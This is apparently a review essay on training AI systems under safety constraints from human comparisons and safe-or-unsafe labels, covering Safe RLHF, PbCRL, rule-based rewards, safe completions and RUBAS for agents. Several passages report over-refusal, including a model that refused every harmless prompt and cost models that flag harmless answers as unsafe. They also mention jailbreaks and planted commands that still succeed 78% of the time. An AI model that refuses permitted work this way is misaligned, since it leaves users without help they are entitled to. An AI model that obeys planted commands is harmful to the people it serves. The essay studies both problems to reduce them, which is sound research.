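The algorithm turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, $\lambda$. It trains the language model on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is over the limit, and lowers it otherwise. With the settings of the third round, an average cost 2 points over the limit would raise $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.08 in one update, and one 2 points under would lower it to 0.92. These updates depend on the zero point of the cost scale. If every cost were 5 points too high, the comparisons would be the same, but $\lambda$ could keep rising for a model that was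 already safe.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful answers to 53% of their evaluation prompts, according to human labels. After three rounds of training, this fell to 2.5%. People also rated the new answers as more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which would correspond to preferring the new model's answer about 89% of the time. Not all of this improvement came from the cost model, because from the second round on the researchers also collected prompts that had provoked harmful answers and trained on them.

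Two further tests help separate the effects of labels and comparisons. In the first, Dai and colleagues fixed the weight on the cost instead of adjusting it, trying seven values between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the weights in between still did worse than Safe RLHF. In the second, they replaced the cost with the output of a safety classifier, and harmlessness improved far less, possibly because a classifier is a poor guide to which of two clearly harmful answers is less bad. The tests support using both labels and comparisons, at least for chatbots that answer one message at a time.

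### Why a correct order can give the wrong average

Li and colleagues accept the combination of comparisons and labels, but argue that the usual loss still sets the limit in the wrong place. The limit applies to an average, and an average depends on how large the costs are. A cost model can put every trajectory in the right order, and on the right side of zero, without getting the sizes right. The following five trajectories illustrate the problem:

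| Trajectory | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 10 | −1 |
| 4 | 15 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 78 | +2 |
| **Average** | **22** | **−0.9** |
| **Limit** | **20** | **0** |

The learned costs are in the correct order, and only the fifth trajectory is above the limit on either scale. But the true average is above the limit, while the learned average is well below it. The system would therefore be treated as safe enough, and training would focus on performance.

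Li and colleagues expect such cases to be common because one accident often leads to another. A robot that hits an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position on its next steps, so its costs keep growing. This produces a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most trajectories have low costs and a few have very high ones. The standard Bradley–Terry loss tends to produce a more symmetrical distribution, which understates the costs of the worst trajectories. When Li and colleagues plotted the costs of 5,000 trajectories from one navigation task, the true average was above the limit, but the standard cost model put it below.

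### The dead zone

Their method, PbCRL (Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning), changes the loss for unsafe trajectories. In the standard loss, the label term for an unsafe trajectory with learned cost $C$ is $-\ln \sigma(C)$, which is already fairly small once the cost is well above zero. PbCRL replaces it with

$$-\ln \sigma(C - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is a positive number, usually 1 at the start. The loss for safe trajectories stays the same. Li and colleagues call the region between 0 and $\delta$ a dead zone, because an unsafe trajectory now has to get past $\delta$, and not just past 0, before the label term treats it as more likely unsafe than safe.

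Labelling a trajectory unsafe pushes its learned cost up. When that cost is 0.5, the strength of the push, measured by the slope of the loss, is 0.38 under the standard loss and 0.62 with a dead zone of 1. When the cost is 3, the values are 0.05 and 0.12, so the dead zone makes a larger relative difference for trajectories whose cost is already far above zero.

Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point and with the same learning rate, an unsafe trajectory always ends up with a higher cost under the new loss, so more trajectories exceed any given high cost. However, the proof assumes that only the label term changes each trajectory's cost. In practice, the comparisons also affect it, and all trajectories share one neural network. The proof also shows only that the tail of the cost distribution gets heavier, not that it comes to match the true tail.

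The judgments contain very little information about the size of the tail. A comparison shows that the fifth trajectory in the table is worse than the fourth, and a label shows that the fifth is over the limit, but neither distinguishes a true cost of 78 from one of 21. If judges made random mistakes, they would disagree less often about pairs that were far apart, and a Bradley–Terry model could use this. Judges who never make mistakes don't provide this clue, so the choice of $\delta$ has to make up for the missing information about the tail.

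PbCRL adjusts $\delta$ while it trains the agent. It periodically collects comparisons and labels for a small batch of new trajectories and measures two violation rates, the share labelled unsafe and the share that the cost model scores above zero. Suppose 20 of 50 trajectories are labelled unsafe. If the cost model scores only 12 above zero, it is underestimating the danger and $\delta$ should grow, whereas if it scores 28 above zero, $\delta$ should shrink.

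This corrects errors about which trajectories are over the limit, but not about how far over they are. In the five-trajectory example, both violation rates are 20%, so the rule would leave $\delta$ unchanged even though the learned average is much too low. Graded labels could help. Ji and colleagues have annotators grade unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe, where minor harm is short-lived and severe harm is widespread and lasting. They use these grades to train a filter for dangerous conversations, but their cost model still learns from binary labels.

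### Results on simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for safety research. In HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, a robot has to run fast without breaking a speed limit. In Goal, Push and Button, it has to reach places or move objects without hitting obstacles. A program used the simulator's true costs to make the judgments. Each method could make up to 20,000 queries to this program, and PbCRL used 18,000 of them before it began training the robot.

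The main baseline was a version of Safe RLHF for robots that used the standard Bradley–Terry loss. It also had safe-or-unsafe labels, so the experiment compares ways of using labels and doesn't test whether labels help. A third method had access to the true costs, so its results show what is achievable. The table gives average true costs over five runs, with the average return (the total reward for performance) in brackets.

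| Task | Cost limit | True costs known | PbCRL | Standard model with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.8 (2619) | 4.7 (2367) | 5.6 (2494) |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.9 (3057) | 4.6 (2659) | 4.9 (2807) |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.0 (5876) | 4.9 (5247) | 5.9 (5948) |
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) |

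PbCRL's average cost was below the limit on all six tasks. The standard model met the limit only on Walker2d and exceeded it by 20% to 35% on the navigation tasks. PbCRL performed almost as well as the method with the true costs on Goal, but earned a third less reward on Push. Some of its runs on Push probably also exceeded the limit, because its average cost was close to the limit and the runs varied widely.

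The learned costs support Li and colleagues' explanation. On Goal, the standard model's learned cost averaged 0.12, almost exactly at its limit of zero, while the true cost was 27. On Button, the learned cost was slightly below zero while the true cost was over 50. A developer who checked only how accurately the model classified trajectories as safe or unsafe would have missed the problem, because the standard model was 85% accurate on Goal, against 87% for PbCRL, and slightly more accurate than PbCRL on Button.

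Li and colleagues also varied the dead zone on two tasks:

| Initial dead zone | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Goal: return | Push: cost (limit 35) | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 34.9 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 30.9 | 3.0 |

The dead zone accounts for most of the method's effect, and making it larger improves safety but reduces performance. A value of 1 was best for both tasks, but Li and colleagues could see this because the simulator gave them the true costs. Developers with only human judgments would find it much harder to tell whether 1 was too low or too high.

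A simpler remedy would be to keep the standard model and require a lower average cost, as Dai and colleagues did with their margin of 3. On Goal, when Li and colleagues trained the standard model with stricter limits, its true cost fell, but it gave a worse balance between performance and safety than PbCRL. They also point out that developers often don't know the true limit as a number, since it exists only in the labellers' judgments.

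PbCRL also benefited from new labels collected during training. When Li and colleagues trained the cost model only in advance, the true cost rose to 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both above the limit. As the robot learns, it produces trajectories unlike those in the original data, so the zero point seems to need checking throughout training.

PbCRL's loss also has a term that rewards the cost model for spreading its costs widely, which gives the robot a clearer signal to learn from. Without this term, the final cost on Goal was almost the same, but the robot broke the limit halfway through training and ended with a return of 20.7 instead of 23.4.

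### A small language model and imperfect judges

The evidence for language models is weaker. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on the data from Safe RLHF and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the trained models' answers with the original model's. Gemini rated PbCRL's answers more harmless than the original's in 82.1% of cases and more helpful in 80.7%, compared with 76.5% and 79.4% for Safe RLHF. The average learned costs were nearly equal, at −3.03 and −2.97. These results suggest that PbCRL can work on text, but win rates don't measure whether either model stayed within a limit on harm, which is what PbCRL is meant to achieve.

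It is also less clear that harmful answers have heavy-tailed costs. A robot's collision can lead to further collisions, but mistakes have less chance to build up when a chatbot answers a single message. An agent that works over many steps is more like the robot. If it gives the wrong people access to a folder, every file it later adds there will leak too. The argument may therefore apply better to agents than to the chatbots Li and colleagues tested it on.

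PbCRL assumes that judgments contain no errors or contradictions. Human judgments do, and the crowdworkers for Safe RLHF agreed with one another on only about two thirds of safety judgments. Li and colleagues tested the assumption by adding errors to the comparisons and measuring how far the learned costs were from the true ones:

| Share of noisy comparisons | Goal: PbCRL | Goal: standard | Blocked road: PbCRL | Blocked road: standard |
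|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On Goal, PbCRL kept its advantage in 2-Wasserstein distance up to 10% noise and lost it at 30%. This distance measures the effort needed to turn one distribution into another, so lower is better. In the blocked-road task, a driving simulation, the two methods' distances were almost equal even without noise, yet only PbCRL stayed within the cost limit. A better match to the true costs therefore can't fully explain PbCRL's safety.

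### Labels without a cost model

Other methods use the labels to change the AI system's behaviour directly. SafeDPO, as *BSO* (2026) describes it, starts with ordinary preference pairs and swaps the winner and the loser whenever the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. In the serial-killer example, the refusal would win even if the judge had preferred the full answer for its usefulness. If both answers are safe, or both unsafe, SafeDPO keeps the original preference. It then trains with a version of the DPO loss that requires a larger gap between the two answers when one is safe and the other is unsafe.

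*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses comparisons only for performance. Judges choose which of two trajectory segments shows the agent doing its task better, and separately label each segment safe or unsafe. Gong and colleagues argue that safety comparisons are often scarce and costly to collect, which challenges the idea that comparisons are always cheaper than labels.

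PreSa scores a segment by how much more likely the trained agent is to take its actions than a reference agent is. It treats a score 1 point above the average for all segments as a 73% chance that the segment is safe. Training must satisfy the performance preferences while keeping the average probability of the correct safety label above a set level. This makes the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely, without a reward model or a cost model whose errors could build up over a long task.

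Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on recorded data from simulated robots and vehicles, using 10,000 pairs of segments judged by a program. They scaled the costs so that the limit was always 1. On ten SafetyGym tasks, PreSa's average cost was 0.78, compared with 1.5 for an adapted version of Safe RLHF, and the two earned similar rewards. On four BulletGym tasks, PreSa's cost was 0.29, compared with 1.71 for the adapted Safe RLHF, but PreSa earned only about half as much reward.

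Raising the required level of correct labels improves safety but reduces performance. On a task called DroneCircle, raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward from 0.60 to 0.54. On BallRun, the cost fell from 1.94 to 0.09 and the reward from 0.35 to 0.19. Only the strictest of the five settings met the limit on DroneCircle, so a moderate setting would have produced an unsafe agent.

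Gong and colleagues also used human judgments for two driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People judged 85% of PreSa's behaviour safe, compared with 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF and 77% for a system trained only on overall preferences, in which people weighed safety and performance together. This is the most direct evidence here that safety labels add something to human comparisons. However, the evaluation used only ten trajectories per method for each of three training runs. PreSa also received separate judgments on safety, so the gain could come from asking about safety separately rather than from using labels, in which case separate safety comparisons might have done as well.

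### When safe answers make up for unsafe ones

PreSa's cost averaged 0.78 across the SafetyGym tasks, but it exceeded the limit on three of them, in one case by 96%. Within a single task, a limit on average cost similarly allows safe answers to offset unsafe ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers, a very polite refusal with a cost of −10 and a dangerous recipe with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the chatbot meets the limit of zero even though half of its answers are unsafe.

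A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give many unsafe answers. In experiments, one model started with an average cost already below the limit but gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the prompts. Training with the average limit made it no safer, because it already met the limit. The published Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B also had an average cost far below zero on test prompts, at −12.5, but 9.4% of its answers still had positive costs.

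Peng and colleagues replace the cost with its positive part:

$$\{C\}^+ = \max(C, 0)$$

The two answers now count as 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the safe answer can't offset the unsafe one. The average reaches zero only when no answer is unsafe. In each batch, the algorithm trains the model only for helpfulness on safe answers, and for both helpfulness and safety on unsafe ones. The penalty's weight grows while unsafe answers remain, up to a maximum, and never falls.

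| Model and method | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Rectified Policy Optimization | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B before training | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Rectified Policy Optimization | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The new method was safer on both models and according to both judges. It also made Alpaca-7B more helpful by the reward model's scores, while Safe RLHF made it less helpful. GPT-4 was much stricter than the cost model, though the two judged partly different prompts. The researchers had also used the cost model in training, so its scores probably overstate the safety of every method trained against it. A rectified cost of zero would mean only that the cost model rated no answers unsafe.

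Rectification also makes better use of labels. A limit on the average cost depends on the size of every cost, which comparisons and two-way labels barely reveal. If the aim is to have no unsafe answers, it matters only whether each cost is above or below zero, and a label records this. The sizes still influence which unsafe answers training corrects first, but underestimating the largest costs can no longer make an unsafe system appear to meet the limit. However, errors near zero become more serious, because if the cost model wrongly gives some harmless answers a positive cost, the penalty keeps growing and pushes the system away from them, which could lead to over-refusal.

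Zero violations may also be unachievable. Peng and colleagues call finding a model that never gives an unsafe answer "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)", and a robot in a crowded room may be unable to do anything without some risk of contact. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) therefore controls the whole distribution of costs. For every level of cost, the trained model should exceed that level no more often than a reference model. In its exact form, this condition depends only on the order of the costs, so stretching the tail of the cost scale would not affect it. Models trained this way could be more harmless than models trained with a limit on average cost, and about as helpful. But the standard is again relative, so a dangerous reference model would allow a dangerous result.

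None of these limits accounts for the chance that a system passes its test by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this by keeping part of the data out of training. Its algorithm chooses a candidate model, then uses the held-out data to calculate an upper bound on unsafe behaviour that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the bound is over the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, even if the candidate's measured average was acceptable. The developer then has to collect more data, find a safer candidate or accept a looser limit.

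## The case for scoring each outcome against a fixed standard

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues argue that the comparisons in Safe RLHF can push harmless answers across the zero point that its labels are meant to set, and that developers should train the cost model on labels alone. In their view, an answer is safe if it meets a standard, regardless of how it compares with other answers to the same question.

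### The argument about two harmless answers

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a question about how locks work. One describes the pins and springs, and the other adds that cheap locks are easy to open. Both are harmless, but a judge who has to choose will probably call the second more harmful. The comparison raises the second answer's harm score and its "harmless" label lowers it, but the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels. With $k$ answers there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons and only $k$ labels, so four answers give 6 comparisons and 4 labels, while eight answers give 28 comparisons and 8 labels.

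Pandit and colleagues work through a simplified case. A very safe answer has a fixed cost of −0.9. Every comparison finds a second harmless answer more harmful than the first, and all $k$ labels call the second one harmless. The loss for the second answer's cost $C$ is then

$$-\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\ln\sigma(C+0.9)\;-\;k\ln\sigma(-C)$$

For $k = 4$, the loss is lowest at a cost of −0.12, which is barely on the safe side. At $k = 5$, that cost moves to the unsafe side. For $k = 8$, it is 0.59, so the cost model would give a harmless answer a 64% chance of being unsafe.

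However, this calculation counts each label only once. In the Safe RLHF loss, each pair adds two label terms, so an answer's label counts once for every comparison that includes the answer. Eight answers produce 28 comparison terms and 56 label terms. With labels counted this way, the second answer's best cost is −0.45, however many answers there are. Comparisons between harmless answers still keep its cost closer to zero, but they can't make it positive. The argument therefore applies to developers who give comparisons more weight than Dai and colleagues did. A neural network can also misjudge a harmless answer because it doesn't fit each answer separately.

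Pandit and colleagues found harmless answers that the Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe, meaning above zero. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the chatbot replied that picking it without a lockpick wasn't realistic and that the character should call a locksmith. The cost model scored this reply 0.80. It gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's sensitivity to alarming words, so the examples don't show that comparisons cause them.

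They also tested the cost model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data. It flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A model trained on only the labels from the same data missed 8 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 22 safe ones. The cost model gave 58% of answers a cost with the correct sign, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% in Dai and colleagues' tests. A difference in how the two teams scaled the scores or set the cut-off could explain part of the gap.

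### A cost model without pairs

The replacement cost model reads one prompt and one answer and returns a probability of harm, $c$, between 0 and 1. Pandit and colleagues started from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a chatbot that already had some safety training, and retrained its last six layers with a new output layer. The main version learned from 2,500 labelled examples, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. For each example, training drives down the loss

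$$-t\ln c-(1-t)\ln(1-c)$$

where $t$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. A harmless answer with a score of 0.35 adds 0.43 to the loss, whatever the other answers to the prompt look like.

Annotators followed a strict rule and marked an answer unsafe if it contained anything that could help somebody cause harm, whatever the user seemed to want. One prompt asked how citizens in a dystopian story might smuggle information past surveillance, and the answer suggested secret codes, messages in bottles and the Tor browser. Annotators labelled it unsafe, and the cost model also rated it unsafe, with a score of 0.994. Many developers would call that answer harmless, and more labels under the same rule would only teach the model to reject such answers more reliably.

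### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues also changed how the chatbot learns from the cost model. Safe RLHF keeps adjusting the weight on the cost during training. Their method, CS-RLHF, uses a fixed weight $\lambda$ and applies it only when the average cost is above the threshold $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(y)]-\lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C(y)]-d,\;0\big)$$

With $\lambda$ at 20 and a threshold of 0.5, a batch of answers with an average cost of 0.6 gets a penalty of 2, and a batch with an average of 0.4 gets none. When Pandit and colleagues let $\lambda$ vary between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe. When they fixed it at 30, every answer scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

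This penalty doesn't prevent the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described. They set any negative cost to zero before averaging, whereas CS-RLHF averages first. If half the answers in a batch have a cost of 0.05 and the other half 0.9, the average is 0.475 and CS-RLHF applies no penalty.

### What "certifiable" covers

The certificate is a theorem about the objective above. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the system that maximises the objective has an average cost of at most $d+\epsilon$. It also earns at least as much reward as the best system that meets the original limit. The guarantee covers the average cost measured by the cost model at the exact optimum. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover individual answers. It also doesn't cover harm that the cost model doesn't detect. Training may stop short of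 the optimum, and it includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which the theorem omits.

The guarantee can also be very loose. If the largest reward is 10 and $\lambda$ is 20, the theorem allows the average cost to exceed the threshold by 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the average cost could then be 1, the worst possible score. Limiting the excess to 0.05 would take a $\lambda$ of 200. Pandit and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trial and didn't use the largest reward, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful limit for the models they trained.

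A second guarantee applies to single answers. The chatbot writes several candidates, and a program returns the one with the highest reward after subtracting $\lambda$ times any cost above the threshold. If at least one candidate is under the threshold and $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen answer's cost is at most $d+\epsilon$. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF. The other four may have been unsafe because the cost model misjudged them, or because none of the ten candidates was safe.

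### Results for labels and penalty

In the most useful experiment, Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty separately. They tested four chatbots on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 jailbreak prompts. People and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, judged the answers.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe (people) | Safe and helpful (people) | Safe (WildGuard) |
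|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted weight | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| Labels only | Adjusted weight | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Labels only | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Each change helped, and together they raised the share of safe answers by 34.5 points, more than the 24.5-point sum of their separate effects. But the new cost model was also trained on different data, which included many jailbreaks, so some of its advantage on a jailbreak benchmark probably comes from the data rather than from dropping comparisons. In a wider test on 1,172 prompts, the difference from Safe RLHF was smaller. People found the CS-RLHF answer more harmless 677 times and the Safe RLHF answer 455 times, with 40 ties.

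### Scoring against a written policy

OpenAI has used written standards in training for several years. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid a problem with human preferences, which is that annotators fall back on their own habits when instructions are vague. In one experiment, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people in other regions.

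Mu and colleagues broke their policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability, $\phi_i$, that each statement is true of an answer. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons. To choose the weights $w_i$, the researchers generated answers of varying quality and fitted the weights until the total reward ranked them correctly. The written rules determined the correct ranking, so comparisons served only to apply the standard.

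In human evaluations, the model trained with these rules avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and answered 97% of harmless prompts. A model trained on human safety data always avoided unsafe content but answered only 85% of harmless prompts. On the F1 score, which combines the two rates, the model trained with the rules scored 97.1 and the one trained on human data scored 91.7. A model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so the rules' advantage over no safety training was small.

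The human data contained too few examples of refusals ranked low, so after the first training run the model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues had to fix the data before running the comparison above.

### Safe completions

The 2024 rules sorted requests into those the model should answer and those it should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) found that this made models too sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same details when the request began by asking how to light the compound at a distance.

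Yuan and colleagues therefore scored the answer itself. One reward model reads the policy for the relevant category of harm and gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The helpfulness score $h$ is multiplied by the safety score $s$, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero, however helpful it is. A detailed answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$ scores 0.09. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.1. General advice that stays within the policy, with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, scores 0.6. A refusal can also score well on helpfulness if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative.

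In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe answers were more helpful by over 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

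OpenAI later used safe completions in its GPT-5 models. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the method. But that experiment compared two ways of applying a written policy, so it can't show whether using a policy works better than comparing pairs of outcomes.

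### Who writes the standard

Mu and colleagues assumed that the people responsible had already agreed on a policy, and did not address how to design one. Yuan and colleagues had to rewrite their policy on illicit behaviour, which had ruled out requests for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new test is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may now describe common methods of car theft in general terms. A written standard makes such a change visible, and developers can apply the change without collecting new human judgments. But they must check that the new rule works with all the others.

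That gets harder as the number of rules grows. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) extracted 405 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and confirmed five conflicts. Under one rule, the model shouldn't change parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change. Under another, code should normally run without errors. The model can't follow both if a user asks it only to add comments to broken code and wants nothing but code back. Five conflicts is not many, but the search may have missed others because it covered only rules with the same level of authority and relied on a language model to propose candidates.

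Even without a conflict, judges can read the same rule differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three language models checked 5,000 answers against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, the judges disagreed about whether an educational answer on loan decisions needed a financial disclaimer. Two developers using the same document but different judges could therefore train their models to different standards.

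One reason Agarwal and colleagues give for preferring comparisons is that a single standard is hard to apply across very different tasks, though their own judge also follows written rules.

### RUBAS: a separate rubric for each task

One way to handle unlike tasks is to write a separate standard for each. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, did this for agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generated most of the training material, including a checklist for each task with up to four parts:

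- **Tool-use safety:** whether the agent uses the right tools, in an acceptable order, and avoids dangerous ones.
- **Argument safety:** whether the information it passes to the tools is correct and permitted.
- **Response safety:** whether its final message is safe.
- **Helpfulness:** whether it completes a legitimate task.

Each item on the checklist is either met or not. Ordinary programs check all of them except whether the agent refused, which a language model decides. If the agent meets a weighted share $p$ of the items in one part, that part scores $2p-1$, which runs from −1 to 1. The reward for the whole trajectory is the weighted average of the four parts:

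$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights depend on the type of task. "Sensitive" tasks are legitimate but risky.

| Type of task | Tool use | Arguments | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The shared folder from the first section would be a sensitive task. Suppose trajectory A, which exposes the payroll file, meets every item except one of two equally important items on arguments. Its argument score is 0, and its reward is 6.5/8.5, or 0.76, compared with 1 for a trajectory that meets every item. The reward stays high despite the leak because trajectory A scores well on the other parts. RUBAS can mark an item as non-negotiable, which gives the whole part a penalty score. If that score were −1, trajectory A would still get 0.53. OpenAI's method multiplies the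 scores, so a safety score of zero would reduce the reward to zero.

Training uses GRPO, which compares the scores of eight attempts at each task, so the fixed scores become relative. An attempt that runs out of space gets −0.5. One with no reasoning in its final response loses 0.6 points, because models might otherwise learn to skip the reasoning.

### Results for agents

Loye and colleagues compared RUBAS with four other methods. "Rule" rewards using tools on harmless tasks, using safe tools on sensitive ones, and refusing without using tools on harmful ones. "Guard model" gives a reward of 1 or −1 based on a safety classifier. "DPO" trains the model on the best and worst of 12 answers, as scored by RUBAS, and "imitation" trains it to copy safe trajectories from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table, risk is the average failure rate on four safety benchmarks, and tool use is accuracy on an ordinary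 function-calling test. "Failed" means the model produced repetitive text or stopped calling tools.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: risk | Tool use | Qwen3-14B: risk | Tool use | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Rule | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 | failed | failed |
| Guard model | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 | failed | failed |
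| DPO | 37.6 | 60.7 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| Imitation | 39.1 | 57.6 | 38.1 | 57.0 | 36.8 | 65.0 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

RUBAS had the lowest risk among the methods that worked, but its lead over the simple rule was 8 points on Qwen3-8B and less than 2 on Qwen3-14B, where planted commands in the user's prompt still succeeded 78% of the time. The function-calling test shows that the agents could still use tools, but it doesn't measure how often they refused harmless tasks that looked dangerous. This omission is serious because 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks were harmful and only 118 were harmless. The DPO result is weak evidence about comparisons in general, since its pairs came from the untrained Qwen3-8B and stayed fixed throughout training.

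Removing response safety from the checklist raised Qwen3-8B's average risk by 12 points, and removing tool-use safety raised it by 5.7 points. Removing argument safety lowered risk by 6.2 points but made tool use 3.8 points less accurate. The argument safety check therefore seems to contribute more to the quality of the agent's work than to its measured safety.

The checklists may also need checking. When people revised GPT-5.1's checklists for 200 tasks, they generally made them stricter, which suggests that some of the original requirements were too loose. Scores under the two versions differed by 0.115 on average. When GPT-5.1 wrote the checklists five times, the scores varied by a similar amount, 0.120.

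### Two outcomes that both pass

A checklist can distinguish two acceptable trajectories that would get the same binary label, but only if it has an item on the difference between them, such as whether the agent based its answer on what the tools returned. A judge comparing the trajectories could notice the difference even if nobody had anticipated it.

Developers can also score safety as pass or fail and leave the ranking to another part of the reward. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes agents whose tasks include program-checkable limits on what they may do. Trajectories that break these limits lose part of their task reward, while the rest keep all of it. Among the trajectories that pass, better work still earns a higher task reward.

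When permissions were restricted, agents trained this way completed the task safely in 91.7% of attempts. The same model did so in 72.9% of attempts before training and 25.0% after training on the task reward alone. Agents trained this way also did more authorised work than the original model, so they weren't safer merely because they did less. The method depends on limits that a program can verify, such as a ban on sharing a payroll file.

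## The case for comparing at the decisive step

Suppose an agent tidies the shared folder twice. Both times it moves the payroll spreadsheet into Finance, and a few steps later it has to decide who may open Finance. In the first attempt it gives the whole team access, and in the second it takes the spreadsheet out before doing so. The attempts also differ in the names of subfolders, the order in which the agent moved files and the wording of its final message. A judge who compares the whole trajectories will prefer the second, but training then applies that verdict to every difference. Lee and colleagues argue that this obscures which step made an attempt safe or unsafe, and that training should instead contrast two actions at the step where the safe and unsafe attempts diverge.

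The experiments use simulated household robots. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, uses images of the room to choose one action at a time, such as opening the fridge or wiping a plate. A step is safety-critical if the agent can take either a safe or an unsafe action, both would still let it finish the task, and the choice determines whether the trajectory is safe. Deciding who may open Finance while the spreadsheet is inside fits this definition. Refusing the task doesn't count as the safe action, because the task would never get done.

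### What each kind of pair rewards

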